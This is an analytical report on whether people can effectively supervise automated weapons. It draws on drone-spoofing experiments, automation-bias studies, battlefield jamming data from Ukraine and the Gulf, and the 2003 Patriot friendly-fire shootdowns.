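The students had some reason to suspect a broken instrument, at least in the second and third scenarios. Both involved false airspeed readings, but light aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure, so false satellite signals would not affect the reading. The first scenario is a better model of a real attack. A questionnaire before the flights asked the students about their trust in GPS and its risks, which may have made some of them more wary.

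The two experiments measured different things, so the difference between their results does not show how much an alert helps. The Duke participants had a warning and two possible answers, while the student pilots had to notice a problem, work out its cause and keep flying. An operator supervising a drone whose software has accepted a false position is in a similar situation to the pilots, except that the drone flies itself and the operator may be watching several others.

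### Choosing when to check

If people can check a drone's position but may not think to, software could tell them when to look. The Duke researchers pursued this idea in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues). They first examined how the 36 participants had compared the camera view with the map. Across 641 attempts, people relied on road patterns 59% of the time and were wrong in 15% of those cases. They were wrong about 20% of the time when they used terrain, such as a coastline, or distinctive buildings.

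Operators can check a drone's position more reliably over some places than others. If the drone is over one grid of suburban streets and the map shows it over another, even a careful operator may not notice the error.

Elfar and colleagues treated the flight as a game between the drone and an attacker who can push it slightly off course at every step. Neither the drone nor its operator can see these pushes until a check succeeds. They then used a program to search for a route and a schedule of operator checks that would work against the worst possible attack, while limiting the number of checks.

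On a 10-by-10 map, the guaranteed chance of a correct check fell as the drone flew more steps without one, even though a large error should be easier to see. An attacker with more time can divert the drone to more places, including some that resemble the reported one. The plan needed more than four checks to guarantee any chance of reaching the target.

These are calculations, and the team tested only parts of the scheme on people. In one test, participants saw a picture of a target area and two other pictures, and chose the one they were less likely to confuse with it. Those with enough time favoured places along the route that the program rated safe. Those under tight time limits showed no such preference, and said afterwards that they had mostly picked the upper picture because they had no time to look at the lower one.

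Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, looked for the best way to investigate an alert. Using a statistical model that infers hidden stages of behaviour from visible actions, they found two dominant strategies, which did not differ significantly in how often they led to the right answer. Teaching all operators the same strategy may therefore matter less than making sure they look at the right time and over recognisable ground.

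### Losing track while monitoring

*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a display for supervising drone fleets, describes three levels of situational awareness. Operators must perceive what is happening, understand what it means and anticipate what will happen next. The student pilots often perceived what was happening but failed to understand what it meant.

People who only monitor a machine find all three levels harder. They make few decisions, so they get little practice and little feedback on how the system behaves, and their minds wander while nothing goes wrong. When the machine fails, they have to work out what it has been doing before they can act. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Making a drone better at flying itself may therefore leave its supervisor less prepared to take over.

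Studies of self-driving cars measure takeover time, usually defined as the interval between the car's request for help and the moment the driver starts to steer or brake. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of this research, treats it as the minimum time a safe handover must allow. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives an average reaction time of about 2.7 seconds, with requests typically coming 3 to 7 seconds before a collision.

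When researchers tested two real cars in situations the software could not handle, the warnings came only about half a second before the car left its lane. The driver was at the wheel with full authority to steer, but anyone who relied on the warning would almost certainly have reacted too late to keep the car in its lane.

Even 2.7 seconds is optimistic for a drone supervisor. Drivers can see the road, already know what steering does, and are timed from the moment the car alerts them. A deceived drone sends no alert, because its software has not detected a problem. Its supervisor must notice the fault, identify the drone, understand the situation and send a command, which must reach the drone before the munition hits.

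### Automation bias

A supervisor may look at the right screen and still accept what the machine shows without checking it enough. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to errors of omission, in which the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which the person follows the machine's bad advice.

Which mistake is more dangerous depends on whether the weapon's operation is supervised or semi-autonomous. In supervised operation, an error of omission lets a wrong attack go ahead. In semi-autonomous operation, failing to act causes a missed attack at worst, and the greater danger is that the operator approves a wrong target because the software proposed it.

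Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment on military advice of this kind, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, which they believed came from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Descriptions of the adviser ranged from extensively tested and trained to still in testing and training.

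People changed their answers in 23% of the cases where they could. After advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. The researchers interpret this pattern as a little knowledge producing too much confidence. People also switched more often in the harder rounds and when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested.

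These rates include switches that corrected a mistake, so they measure how much people relied on advice, not whether they relied on it too much. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, where guessing would have produced 2.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what makes people defer to a machine than about how often a competent operator would wrongly do so.

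*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the others. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the others.

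Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, it led to errors in an estimated 8% or so of trials for the cadets and about 18% for the civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as distrust in algorithms. That figure is doubtful because the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number expected if the count included every easy round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). Many of the counted rejections were then probably cases in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

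The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, although this label had no connection with whether the advice was right. The researchers regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary use. An enemy who learns to deceive a well-tested recognition model creates the same situation as in the experiment, because the operator's trust rests on peacetime tests that no longer apply. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these mistakes when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

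None of this tests errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. For supervised weapons, the lack of evidence on omissions is the more important gap.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in unclear images. Participants reversed their identifications when an artificial agent randomly disagreed with them. People seem more resistant to machine influence on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants may distrust a machine's ethics but still trust it to identify targets, and an enemy who deceives a recognition model exploits that trust.

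Time pressure does not have a consistent effect either. In some experiments, people under time pressure relied on the machine more, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists who use AI, cites others in which they relied on it less.

### How many drones one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle "fan-out". In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a robot can work usefully after each instruction, divided by the time the operator must spend on it. If every drone needs 10 seconds of attention once a minute, one person can handle six.

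The same arithmetic applies to checks for false navigation signals. In this hypothetical example, the operator does nothing but check one drone after another, taking 20 seconds for each. The enemy makes each drone drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second, as in the first stage of the yacht experiment.

| Drones per operator | Time between checks of the same drone | Drift between checks |
|---|---|---|
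| 3 | 1 minute | 30 m |
| 6 | 2 minutes | 60 m |
| 40 | 13 minutes | 400 m |
| 100 | 33 minutes | 1,000 m |

An operator supervising six drones might check one too early to see anything wrong. If there were 100, a short-range drone could finish its mission before the operator first checked it.

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes research by Julie Adams, a computer scientist there, that seems to contradict this. According to IEEE Spectrum, swarm commanders most often became overloaded when they had to devise several new tactics or check which vehicles were ready to launch. Adams suggests that the number of robots may matter less than researchers had thought. But the experiment studied whether the workload overwhelmed the commanders, not whether they would notice if a drone had gone wrong. A person can direct 100 drones by giving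 orders to the group, and may find this manageable partly because they are not examining each one.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, came closer to testing whether people notice failures. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones moving across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour, out of four. Accuracy fell when the number of drones rose by eight or more from one clip to the next, and improved when the number dropped by as much. Changes of two or four made no clear difference to accuracy, although people tended to report a higher workload just after a small decrease than when the number had stayed the same.

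This matters for swarms because their size can change suddenly, for example when a second wave arrives. The researchers point out that software could detect a missing drone, so they used the task only to measure how well people track many objects. A deceived drone is harder to spot than a missing one because it still appears in a plausible place on the map.

Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, gave a pilot control of increasing numbers of drones, asked where particular drones were, and timed how long the pilot's gaze took to respond. This measure is more objective than asking pilots whether they feel overloaded, and an army could use it to test its own crews.

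### From the simulator to combat

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or volunteers recruited for surveys and online tasks. Trained crews might do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments on automation bias and reports much weaker evidence of it when experts did tasks from their own work. All four studies that found no bias were of this type, while many that did find it used online workers with no stake in the answer. The West Point results are consistent with this, although the cadets were also students, about 22 years old, who classified pictures for a tiny amount of course credit.

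Combat could also make performance worse. Crews work long shifts, and some are tired or under fire. The Duke sessions lasted 18 minutes and the camera picture was always available, whereas a drone's video in war may be blurred, delayed or missing. The simulated attacker followed a fixed schedule and did not learn from the operators' reactions. Several student pilots did things that would have been serious hazards in a real aircraft, which suggests that they did not fully treat the danger as real.

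Nobody in the Duke or student-pilot experiments had to decide whether to stop an armed drone. A Duke participant who sent home a drone that was working properly lost little. A soldier who calls off a strike because the picture looks odd may leave an enemy gun firing at their own side. That risk could make real supervisors slower to intervene than these results suggest, but the experiments cannot show by how much. They do show that untrained people can recognise a deceived drone under good conditions, so human supervision is sometimes useful.

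### What supervision needs

The first requirement is that the operator has an independent channel and uses it. Video worked at Duke because the attack changed the reported position but not the video. Video would work less well over featureless ground, and not at all if an intruder had replaced it.

Supervisors also need time. An operator with good video might catch a false position during a 20-minute search but has little chance during a 10-second dive. Designers can move the decision earlier, for instance by having the drone wait for approval before it dives, so that it does not attack if the operator is distracted or the link fails.

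An operator's workload has to leave time for checks. No single number of drones is safe in every case, because the limit depends on how long each check takes, how quickly an attack does harm and what else the operator has to do. Good alerts raise the limit considerably, but only for attacks that the software can detect, and the navigation filter accepts some false signals without flagging them.

The operator needs formal authority to stop the weapon and the practical ability to use it. The stop command has to reach the drone, the weapon has to obey it, and commanders have to accept that careful supervisors will sometimes call off attacks that should have gone ahead. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures may require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, so that even an operator without automation bias would approve its mistakes.

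## Observations from the wars in Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, orders to stop an attack often do not reach the drone, because both armies jam radio and satellite signals along the front. The war shows how interference affects weapons in real use, on a scale no experiment could match, but without an experiment's controls. The figures come mostly from the two armies, manufacturers and analysts who interviewed them, and many are percentages without a stated number of flights.

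### Drones that lose their radio link

Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to the best-known early estimate. The figure comes from *Meatgrinder*, a study of the war's second year by Watling and Reynolds for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The study also estimates that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 km of front. UAS Vision, a trade news site, reported that the loss figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers. It covers losses from every cause. *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében*, an article in the Hungarian magazine Qubit, cites RUSI for the claim that jamming caused most of the losses, but the study's own summary gives no share for jamming.

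Totals like this are little help in understanding today's drones, because most small attack drones are single-use and never come back, whether they hit or miss. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, puts Ukraine's drone use at more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Hit rates are more informative if it is clear which flights they include.

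The most detailed breakdown comes from one team. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months with a Ukrainian unit in the Donbas. The author, a former Slovak officer, flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. He kept his own statistics:

| What happened | Share of flights |
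|---|---|
| Drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| Drone hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down without warning | About 3% |
| Another drone's signals interfered | At least 3% |
| Other causes (the remainder) | About 10% |

Jajcay does not give the number of flights. His 43% success rate excludes missions that his team refused because of weather, faults or known interference. Including them lowers the rate to between 20 and 30%. Other weapons had already hit most of the targets, so even the 43% rate overstates what the drones achieved.

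Other estimates are lower. Ukrainian operators told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, although very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50% (*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*). Qubit, without naming a source, gives 40 to 60% for favourable conditions in 2023 and less than 20 to 30% for heavily jammed sectors by mid-2024. A Russian counter-drone unit told the newspaper Izvestia that 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones near Bakhmut failed to reach their targets (The EurAsian Times, *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*). The unit had reason to exaggerate, but its figure is close to the one the Ukrainian operators gave CSIS.

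Drones can lose their link without enemy interference. Hills and buildings block the signal, and FPV drones often lose contact as they descend towards a target. Jajcay writes that Ukrainian infantry who heard a drone would switch on portable jammers before finding out whose it was. Watling and Reynolds found that Russian forces, too, generally used jammers without regard for the effect on other Russian equipment. A pilot whose screen goes blank may therefore not know why, and the cause matters when the crew decides whether to send another drone the same way.

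### Keeping the operator connected

Armies have responded to jamming partly by protecting the control link. Molloy reports that FPV drones mainly used two control frequencies in 2023, 868 and 915 megahertz. They now use frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and a defender needs many more jammers to cover that range. Newer digital links also hop between frequencies. Some units send one drone to destroy the jammer before the others take off.

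A more complete solution is to replace the radio with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre behind it, which carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare, first documented Russian drones of this type on March 7, 2024. By January 2026 they typically had a range of 15 to 25 km, and Molloy cites reports of 40 to 50 km since.

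Jammers cannot affect the fibre, but it creates other problems. According to Jajcay, who did not use these drones himself, a drone with 10 km of cable costs about twice as much as a radio model. It also cannot easily circle or double back without tangling the fibre. One of Molloy's interviewees described drones flying slowly through wooded parts of the Kursk region to avoid snagging, which let Ukrainian soldiers bring them down with shotguns. Qubit reports that Ukrainian units have followed fibres back to Russian launch sites and destroyed the sites with rockets.

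Sources disagree about how common fibre-optic cable has become on drones. Qubit calls it a dead end that Ukraine never adopted widely, while StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) claims that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones use it. The percentages are hard to verify, but Molloy's interviewees describe ground near Pokrovsk strewn with fibres that wrap around axles and stop vehicles, so Qubit's account seems out of date.

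Fibre-optic drones show that, within a few tens of kilometres and over suitable ground, jamming does not force an army to choose between autonomous drones and drones that fail. The operator can watch and steer the drone through its cable until impact. Some crews land one beside a road, wait for hours, and take off when a vehicle appears. Scharre considers a long wait for an unknown target the most dangerous feature of an unsupervised weapon, but the cable lets a person supervise the drone throughout the wait.

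### Shells and bombs that lose their position

Satellite-guided shells and bombs have no operator after launch, so jamming their navigation shows what happens when a weapon loses its main source of information and nobody can correct its course. The best figures are for Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers by GPS.

Kyiv Post, relaying the New York Times, reported that Ukrainian researchers studied nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023 and found that the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. The Washington Post, reprinted in the Sun Journal, reported a similar drop, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments that attributed it to jamming. The New York Times reporters saw one of the two reports and had the other described to them, according to the version of their article in the Japan Times (2024). The newspapers were evidently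 drawing on the same Ukrainian research, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. The assessment relied on people seeing where the shells landed, but crews fired far fewer in the later months, and many of those landed unobserved. Other countries' guided shells, including some that don't use GPS, also became less effective, and the Washington Post could not establish why. Jamming may therefore not explain the whole decline.

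The same assessments and interviews cover several other weapons:

| Weapon | Reported performance |
|---|---|
| JDAM, a guidance kit for aircraft bombs | Missed by between 20 m and 1.2 km in one early period; hit rate above 60% for much of 2023 |
| Guided rockets from HIMARS launchers | Jamming can make them miss by 15 m or more |
| GBU-39, a small bomb dropped from aircraft | Nearly 90% hit |
| The same bomb launched from the ground | Ineffective |
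| Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile | Less susceptible to jamming because it has two other ways to navigate |

The performance of guided weapons changed quickly. JDAM bombs surprised the Russians in February 2023, began missing within weeks, improved after the manufacturer updated them in May and reached their lowest hit rate in July. Ukrainian officials expected weapons that still worked in 2024 to decline in the same way within a year. Such changes make it hard for an army to rely on predictions of what its unsupervised weapons will do, because a prediction based on spring results could be badly wrong by summer. Results can also transfer poorly between launch methods. The GBU-39 did well when launched from aircraft but badly when launched from the ground. However, the Pentagon's acquisition chief attributed the failure of a ground-launched weapon, which experts took to be the GBU-39,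 to several causes besides jamming.

Near Bakhmut, a Ukrainian battalion commander used a reconnaissance drone to follow a HIMARS strike and saw every rocket miss. He could not correct rockets already in flight. But a second drone overhead provides an independent channel of information about a strike, which helps with the next attack even when it comes too late for the current one.

These hit rates don't show what the stray weapons struck. A bomb that lands 1.2 km from its target might fall in a field or on a house. Interference can also endanger bystanders by changing which weapons an army wants. In January 2024, Ukraine's military command asked its supporters for unguided M26 rockets, which jamming cannot affect. The rockets scatter small bombs over a wide area, so they can hit something even when the aim is poor.

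### Long-range drones and false signals

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres to a target and explode on impact. There are too many to shoot down, so Ukraine has increasingly used electronic warfare to make them less accurate, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. One method is to send false navigation signals like those used at White Sands.

It is much less clear how many Shaheds go off course than how many fail to arrive. Ukrainian Air Force officials said that about 5% of Russian drones reached their targets in the first quarter of 2025 and 15% in the second, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Petriv in *Russia’s Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn*. Molloy gives an interception rate of 92% for May 2026. These figures come largely from the defending side, and none separates drones that gunners shot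 down from drones that false signals sent off course.

A diverted Shahed still carries its warhead, but air defenders count the diversion as a success if the drone misses its target, wherever it lands. Russia would learn little from such a failure unless the drone transmitted its position or somebody reported the explosion. The percentages are evidence that Ukraine can defeat most of these drones, but not that false signals make them harmless.

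Ukraine's own long-range drones face similar losses. Ukrainian officers told RUSI that only about 10% reach well-defended targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) reports that it takes 100 to 150 drones to get ten through. Those losses include drones brought down by guns and missiles as well as by jamming.

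Some of Ukraine's long-range drones compare their camera view with stored satellite images to navigate across the roughly 60 km belt of jammers along the Russian border. CSIS reports that a flight plan typically contains more than 1,000 waypoints, chosen to avoid air defences. But operators still control the final approach of the Lyutyi, one of the most successful of these drones, mainly by hand. One operator described attacking a target over 1,250 km away, and Ukrainian officials would not explain how operators stay in contact with the drones at such distances.

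As with the American bombs, early success may not last. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports that the FP-1, another Ukrainian long-range drone, went through a "long and steep decline" in effectiveness after surprising Russian defences in late 2024. Its manufacturer says it may be recovering.

### Jamming in the Gulf

The war that began with US and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2026 spread the same kind of interference across a busy shipping region. Gaur, in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, reports that the crisis brought the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record, with jamming and spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz and the Gulf of Aden. The article draws on an interview with Federico Mantellassi of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, but relies on media reports for what happened at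 sea.

It reports that ships face a higher risk of collision and that aid workers can no longer rely on navigation or communications. It does not cover the effects of the interference on drones or missiles. The interference in the Gulf is therefore useful evidence that an army cannot count on satellite signals anywhere near such a war, but it provides no failure rate to compare with those from Ukraine.

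Mantellassi calls the loss of radio links "one of the key justifications" for adding AI to weapons. The war in Ukraine provides the better evidence of how well AI makes up for lost links.

### Terminal guidance in combat

Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is among the most widely used guidance systems in Ukraine. A pilot flies the drone towards the target area by video, while the display shows how degraded the signal is. If jamming becomes severe, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot sees a target and locks on, the software flies the rest of the way, though the pilot can still adjust the aim slightly if the link works.

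This works particularly well against the portable jammers that Russian troops use to protect valuable equipment, because those jammers have a range of only about 200 to 300 m. The TFL-1, another Ukrainian system, guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 m, according to a Le Monde report cited in Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. The pilot can therefore lock on before the drone enters the jammed area. At 60 km/h, a speed one of Molloy's interviewees mentions for such drones, the drone would then be on its own for about 30 seconds. The ZIR system reportedly operates alone for up to 3 km, which would take three minutes at the same speed.

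CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who want to sell the systems, and CSIS does not give the number of flights. The claim that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine is not separate evidence, because a 12% success rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate means between one and two.

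Jajcay's figures allow a rough check of CSIS's 70 to 80% hit rate. Radio problems of all kinds ended about 37% of his team's flights. If those drones had carried on and done as well as the rest, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to 68%, so CSIS's figure is plausible. But that is an improvement by a factor of about 1.6, not three or four. The larger factor depends on a starting hit rate of 10 to 20%, and the software would help most where pilots are inexperienced. The software would also look more effective if the count included only drones that had survived long enough for their pilots to lock on.

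The definition of a hit is also loose. Ukrainian forces expect these drones to land within a "reasonable radius", so they will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point. This imprecision hardly matters when the tank is in a field, but it might endanger bystanders when the target is a van parked outside a clinic.

In 2024, Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance, around 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an analyst's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have such guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that by July 2026 terminal guidance had spread from FPV drones to larger fixed-wing ones, which were attacking Russian supply convoys in a zone about 150 miles deep. Axe, a journalist, considers the jamming problem that Jajcay described largely solved.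 His article is informed reporting on how common the technology has become, but it does not measure how often the drones hit their targets.

The drones in all these accounts are far less autonomous than the word "AI" might suggest. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets. A Ukrainian National Guard programmer told Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that drones now have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, Ukraine's defence minister said one interceptor automated 95% of the work of shooting down a Shahed, but it still required a click from its operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* concludes that nobody has fielded a system that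 can do the whole job on its own, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

The combat figures therefore mostly cover the seconds or minutes after a person has chosen a target, so they are weak evidence about weapons that search for targets by themselves.

### The case for letting the drone finish

When a pilot loses contact near the ground, the old method is to climb, point the drone at the target and hope that momentum carries it there. Qubit describes drones that lost video a few hundred metres short of the target, then flew on blind until they crashed or ran out of power. Nobody can correct the drone in either case. Terminal guidance removes no supervision in these cases, because jamming or terrain has already cut the pilot off, and it gives the drone a way to keep following the vehicle the pilot chose.

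Even if guidance makes a mistake more likely on each flight, it may reduce the total number of mistakes by letting an army send fewer drones. For example, a hypothetical army that needs 75 correct hits would have to send 100 guided drones if 75% of them succeed, or 500 unguided drones if 15% succeed. If 4% of guided flights and 1% of unguided flights hit a wrong object, the guided drones would cause four wrong hits and the unguided ones five.

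That result depends heavily on how much guidance improves the hit rate. With the rates estimated from Jajcay's figures, 68% with guidance and 43% without, guided drones would cause more wrong hits overall if they were more than about 1.6 times as likely as unguided ones to hit the wrong target on each flight. The humanitarian argument for guidance is therefore strong where pilots now miss nearly everything and much weaker where they are already accurate. The wrong-hit rates in the example are invented, and CSIS's success rates do not show how often drones hit the wrong target.

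Locking on early also has a disadvantage when the link would have survived, because the pilot commits to a target using a worse picture. A vehicle looks a tenth as large from 1 km as from 100 m, and many FPV drones still use poor analogue video. A pilot who flies all the way in gets a steadily better view and can break off on seeing a red cross or a child. The VGI-9 does allow small changes after lock-on while the link lasts.

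Seeing the target live doesn't protect civilians if the pilot intends to attack them. The Institute for the Study of War notes that FPV drones should in theory allow greater care because the operator sees the target in real time. Yet Russian pilots hit clearly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari", and a United Nations inquiry into it in southern Ukraine found war crimes and crimes against humanity. The drones did what their operators intended, so these attacks are not failures in Scharre's sense, but they are a reason to expect less protection from human control alone.

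### Drones that avoid jammers by themselves

Manufacturers are also developing drones that respond to the enemy's radio emissions without waiting for a person. L3Harris (2026), an American defence company, announced in March that it had tested such a system in simulation with Shield AI, which makes autonomy software. On July 16, L3Harris reported a live flight test.

Several aircraft detected and analysed radio signals and shared their findings through L3Harris's DiSCO software. Shield AI's Hivemind software, running aboard an L3Harris drone called Green Wolf, then redirected trailing drones through a zone it assessed as safe. According to the companies, no person intervened.

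This claim comes from two manufacturers with a product to sell. They do not say how many attempts they made or how many failed, and they mention no independent observer. They also do not describe an opponent who tried to mislead the drones, which would be a more revealing test. If drones steer away from any signal that resembles a threat, an enemy could place cheap transmitters to push them towards a real threat, which would be behavioural exploitation of the kind described earlier. The aircraft also have to share their findings, so jamming the links between them could leave those following on their original route.

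Rerouting around a jammer is a fairly low-risk use of autonomy, because the drones in the test were choosing a path and not a target. A wrong path could still waste the aircraft or take an armed one over people its planners had meant to avoid.

### Misses that nobody sees

If jamming cuts the video before a guided drone strikes, its crew knows only that contact ended. A direct hit, a crash in a ditch and an attack on the wrong lorry would all look the same on screen. The crew usually can't recover a recording, because the drone destroys itself on impact or comes down in enemy territory.

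The usual remedy is to have a second drone watch the strike. Molloy describes Russian reconnaissance drones that find a Ukrainian gun, direct a Lancet loitering munition to it and stay overhead to confirm the result. Ukrainian FPV crews often have a navigator who can watch video from other drones tracking the target. This can reveal a wrong hit if the same jammer has not also cut the observing drone's link.

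Ukraine uses such evidence to manage its forces. Its defence minister said that drones carried out 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, each confirmed by video, as reported in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. The E-Points scheme uses verified results to assess drone units (President of Ukraine, 2026). The video requirement makes the count more credible than an ordinary wartime claim, although the government both checks the strikes and announces the total.

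Compared with Molloy's figure of more than 200,000 drones a month, this is roughly one confirmed strike for every three drones used. The ratio is crude because bomber drones can make many strikes and some of the other drones carried no weapon, nor can we tell from it what happened on the remaining flights. Because the system verifies successes, crews have good reason to submit video of strikes on military targets but little reason to submit video of strikes that hit civilian vehicles.

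Missing video could distort hit rates badly. Suppose a unit makes 100 guided attacks and films 60, and 45 of the filmed attacks hit the chosen target, a rate of 75%. The 40 unfilmed attacks might all have missed or all have hit, so the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. Worse, the unfilmed attacks would tend to be those in the heaviest jamming, where the drones depended most on their own software. The Excalibur study had the same weakness in its later months.

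A drone's wreckage is more useful to the enemy than to the side that launched it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 AI-relevant components, including processors, memory and sensors, from Russian uncrewed systems, and more than half of the recovered components came from companies based in the United States. Such parts show how much computing power a drone had, but not how its software identified a vehicle. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that the Russians cannot copy it from a captured drone. The encryption should also help against evasion attacks, but it would presumably make it harder for an outside investigator to explain why a drone hit the wrong target.

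Even a filmed hit may be a mistake. Both armies use inflatable tanks and false gun positions, which CSIS says confuse both recognition software and human operators. In the same paper, CSIS says AI can see through decoys that deceive the human eye, but gives no error rates to support this. If a drone blows up a convincing decoy, the observer overhead may well record a destroyed gun.

The 70 to 80% success rate likewise does not separate failed attacks into crashes, near misses and wrong targets. For now a person usually chooses the target, which limits the software's opportunities to choose badly. The company behind ZIR wants to remove that step. Its model already recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, and the company is working on drones that can find and attack targets within a set area without communications. If such a drone attacked the wrong minivan, the drone's crew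 would not have chosen the vehicle or seen the strike.

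## Case reports of failures in automated weapons and warning systems

A drone lost over enemy lines rarely leaves enough evidence to explain its failure. But when an air-defence battery shoots down an aircraft from its own side, investigators usually have wreckage, recordings and witnesses, from which they can work out what failed, who could have noticed and how long that person had.

### The Patriot and its two modes

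Patriot is an American ground-based system that finds incoming missiles and aircraft with radar and fires interceptors at them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the author's more than 35 years of work on Patriot as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the US Army Research Laboratory. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, which makes it semi-autonomous. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, which is supervised operation. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

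The firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 with official guidance against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" and began to rely on the mode without good reason.

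During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the summary report of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Within two weeks, Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

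### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot interceptor hit it and killed both crew members. Some later accounts, including Scharre's, give the date as March 24.

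The mistake began with Patriot's classification software, which identified hostile missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, though the inquiry thought they should have covered only the threat from Iraq. As the Tornado descended, its path met the criteria, and the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot's display shows the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so the crew had no picture from which they might have recognised an aircraft.

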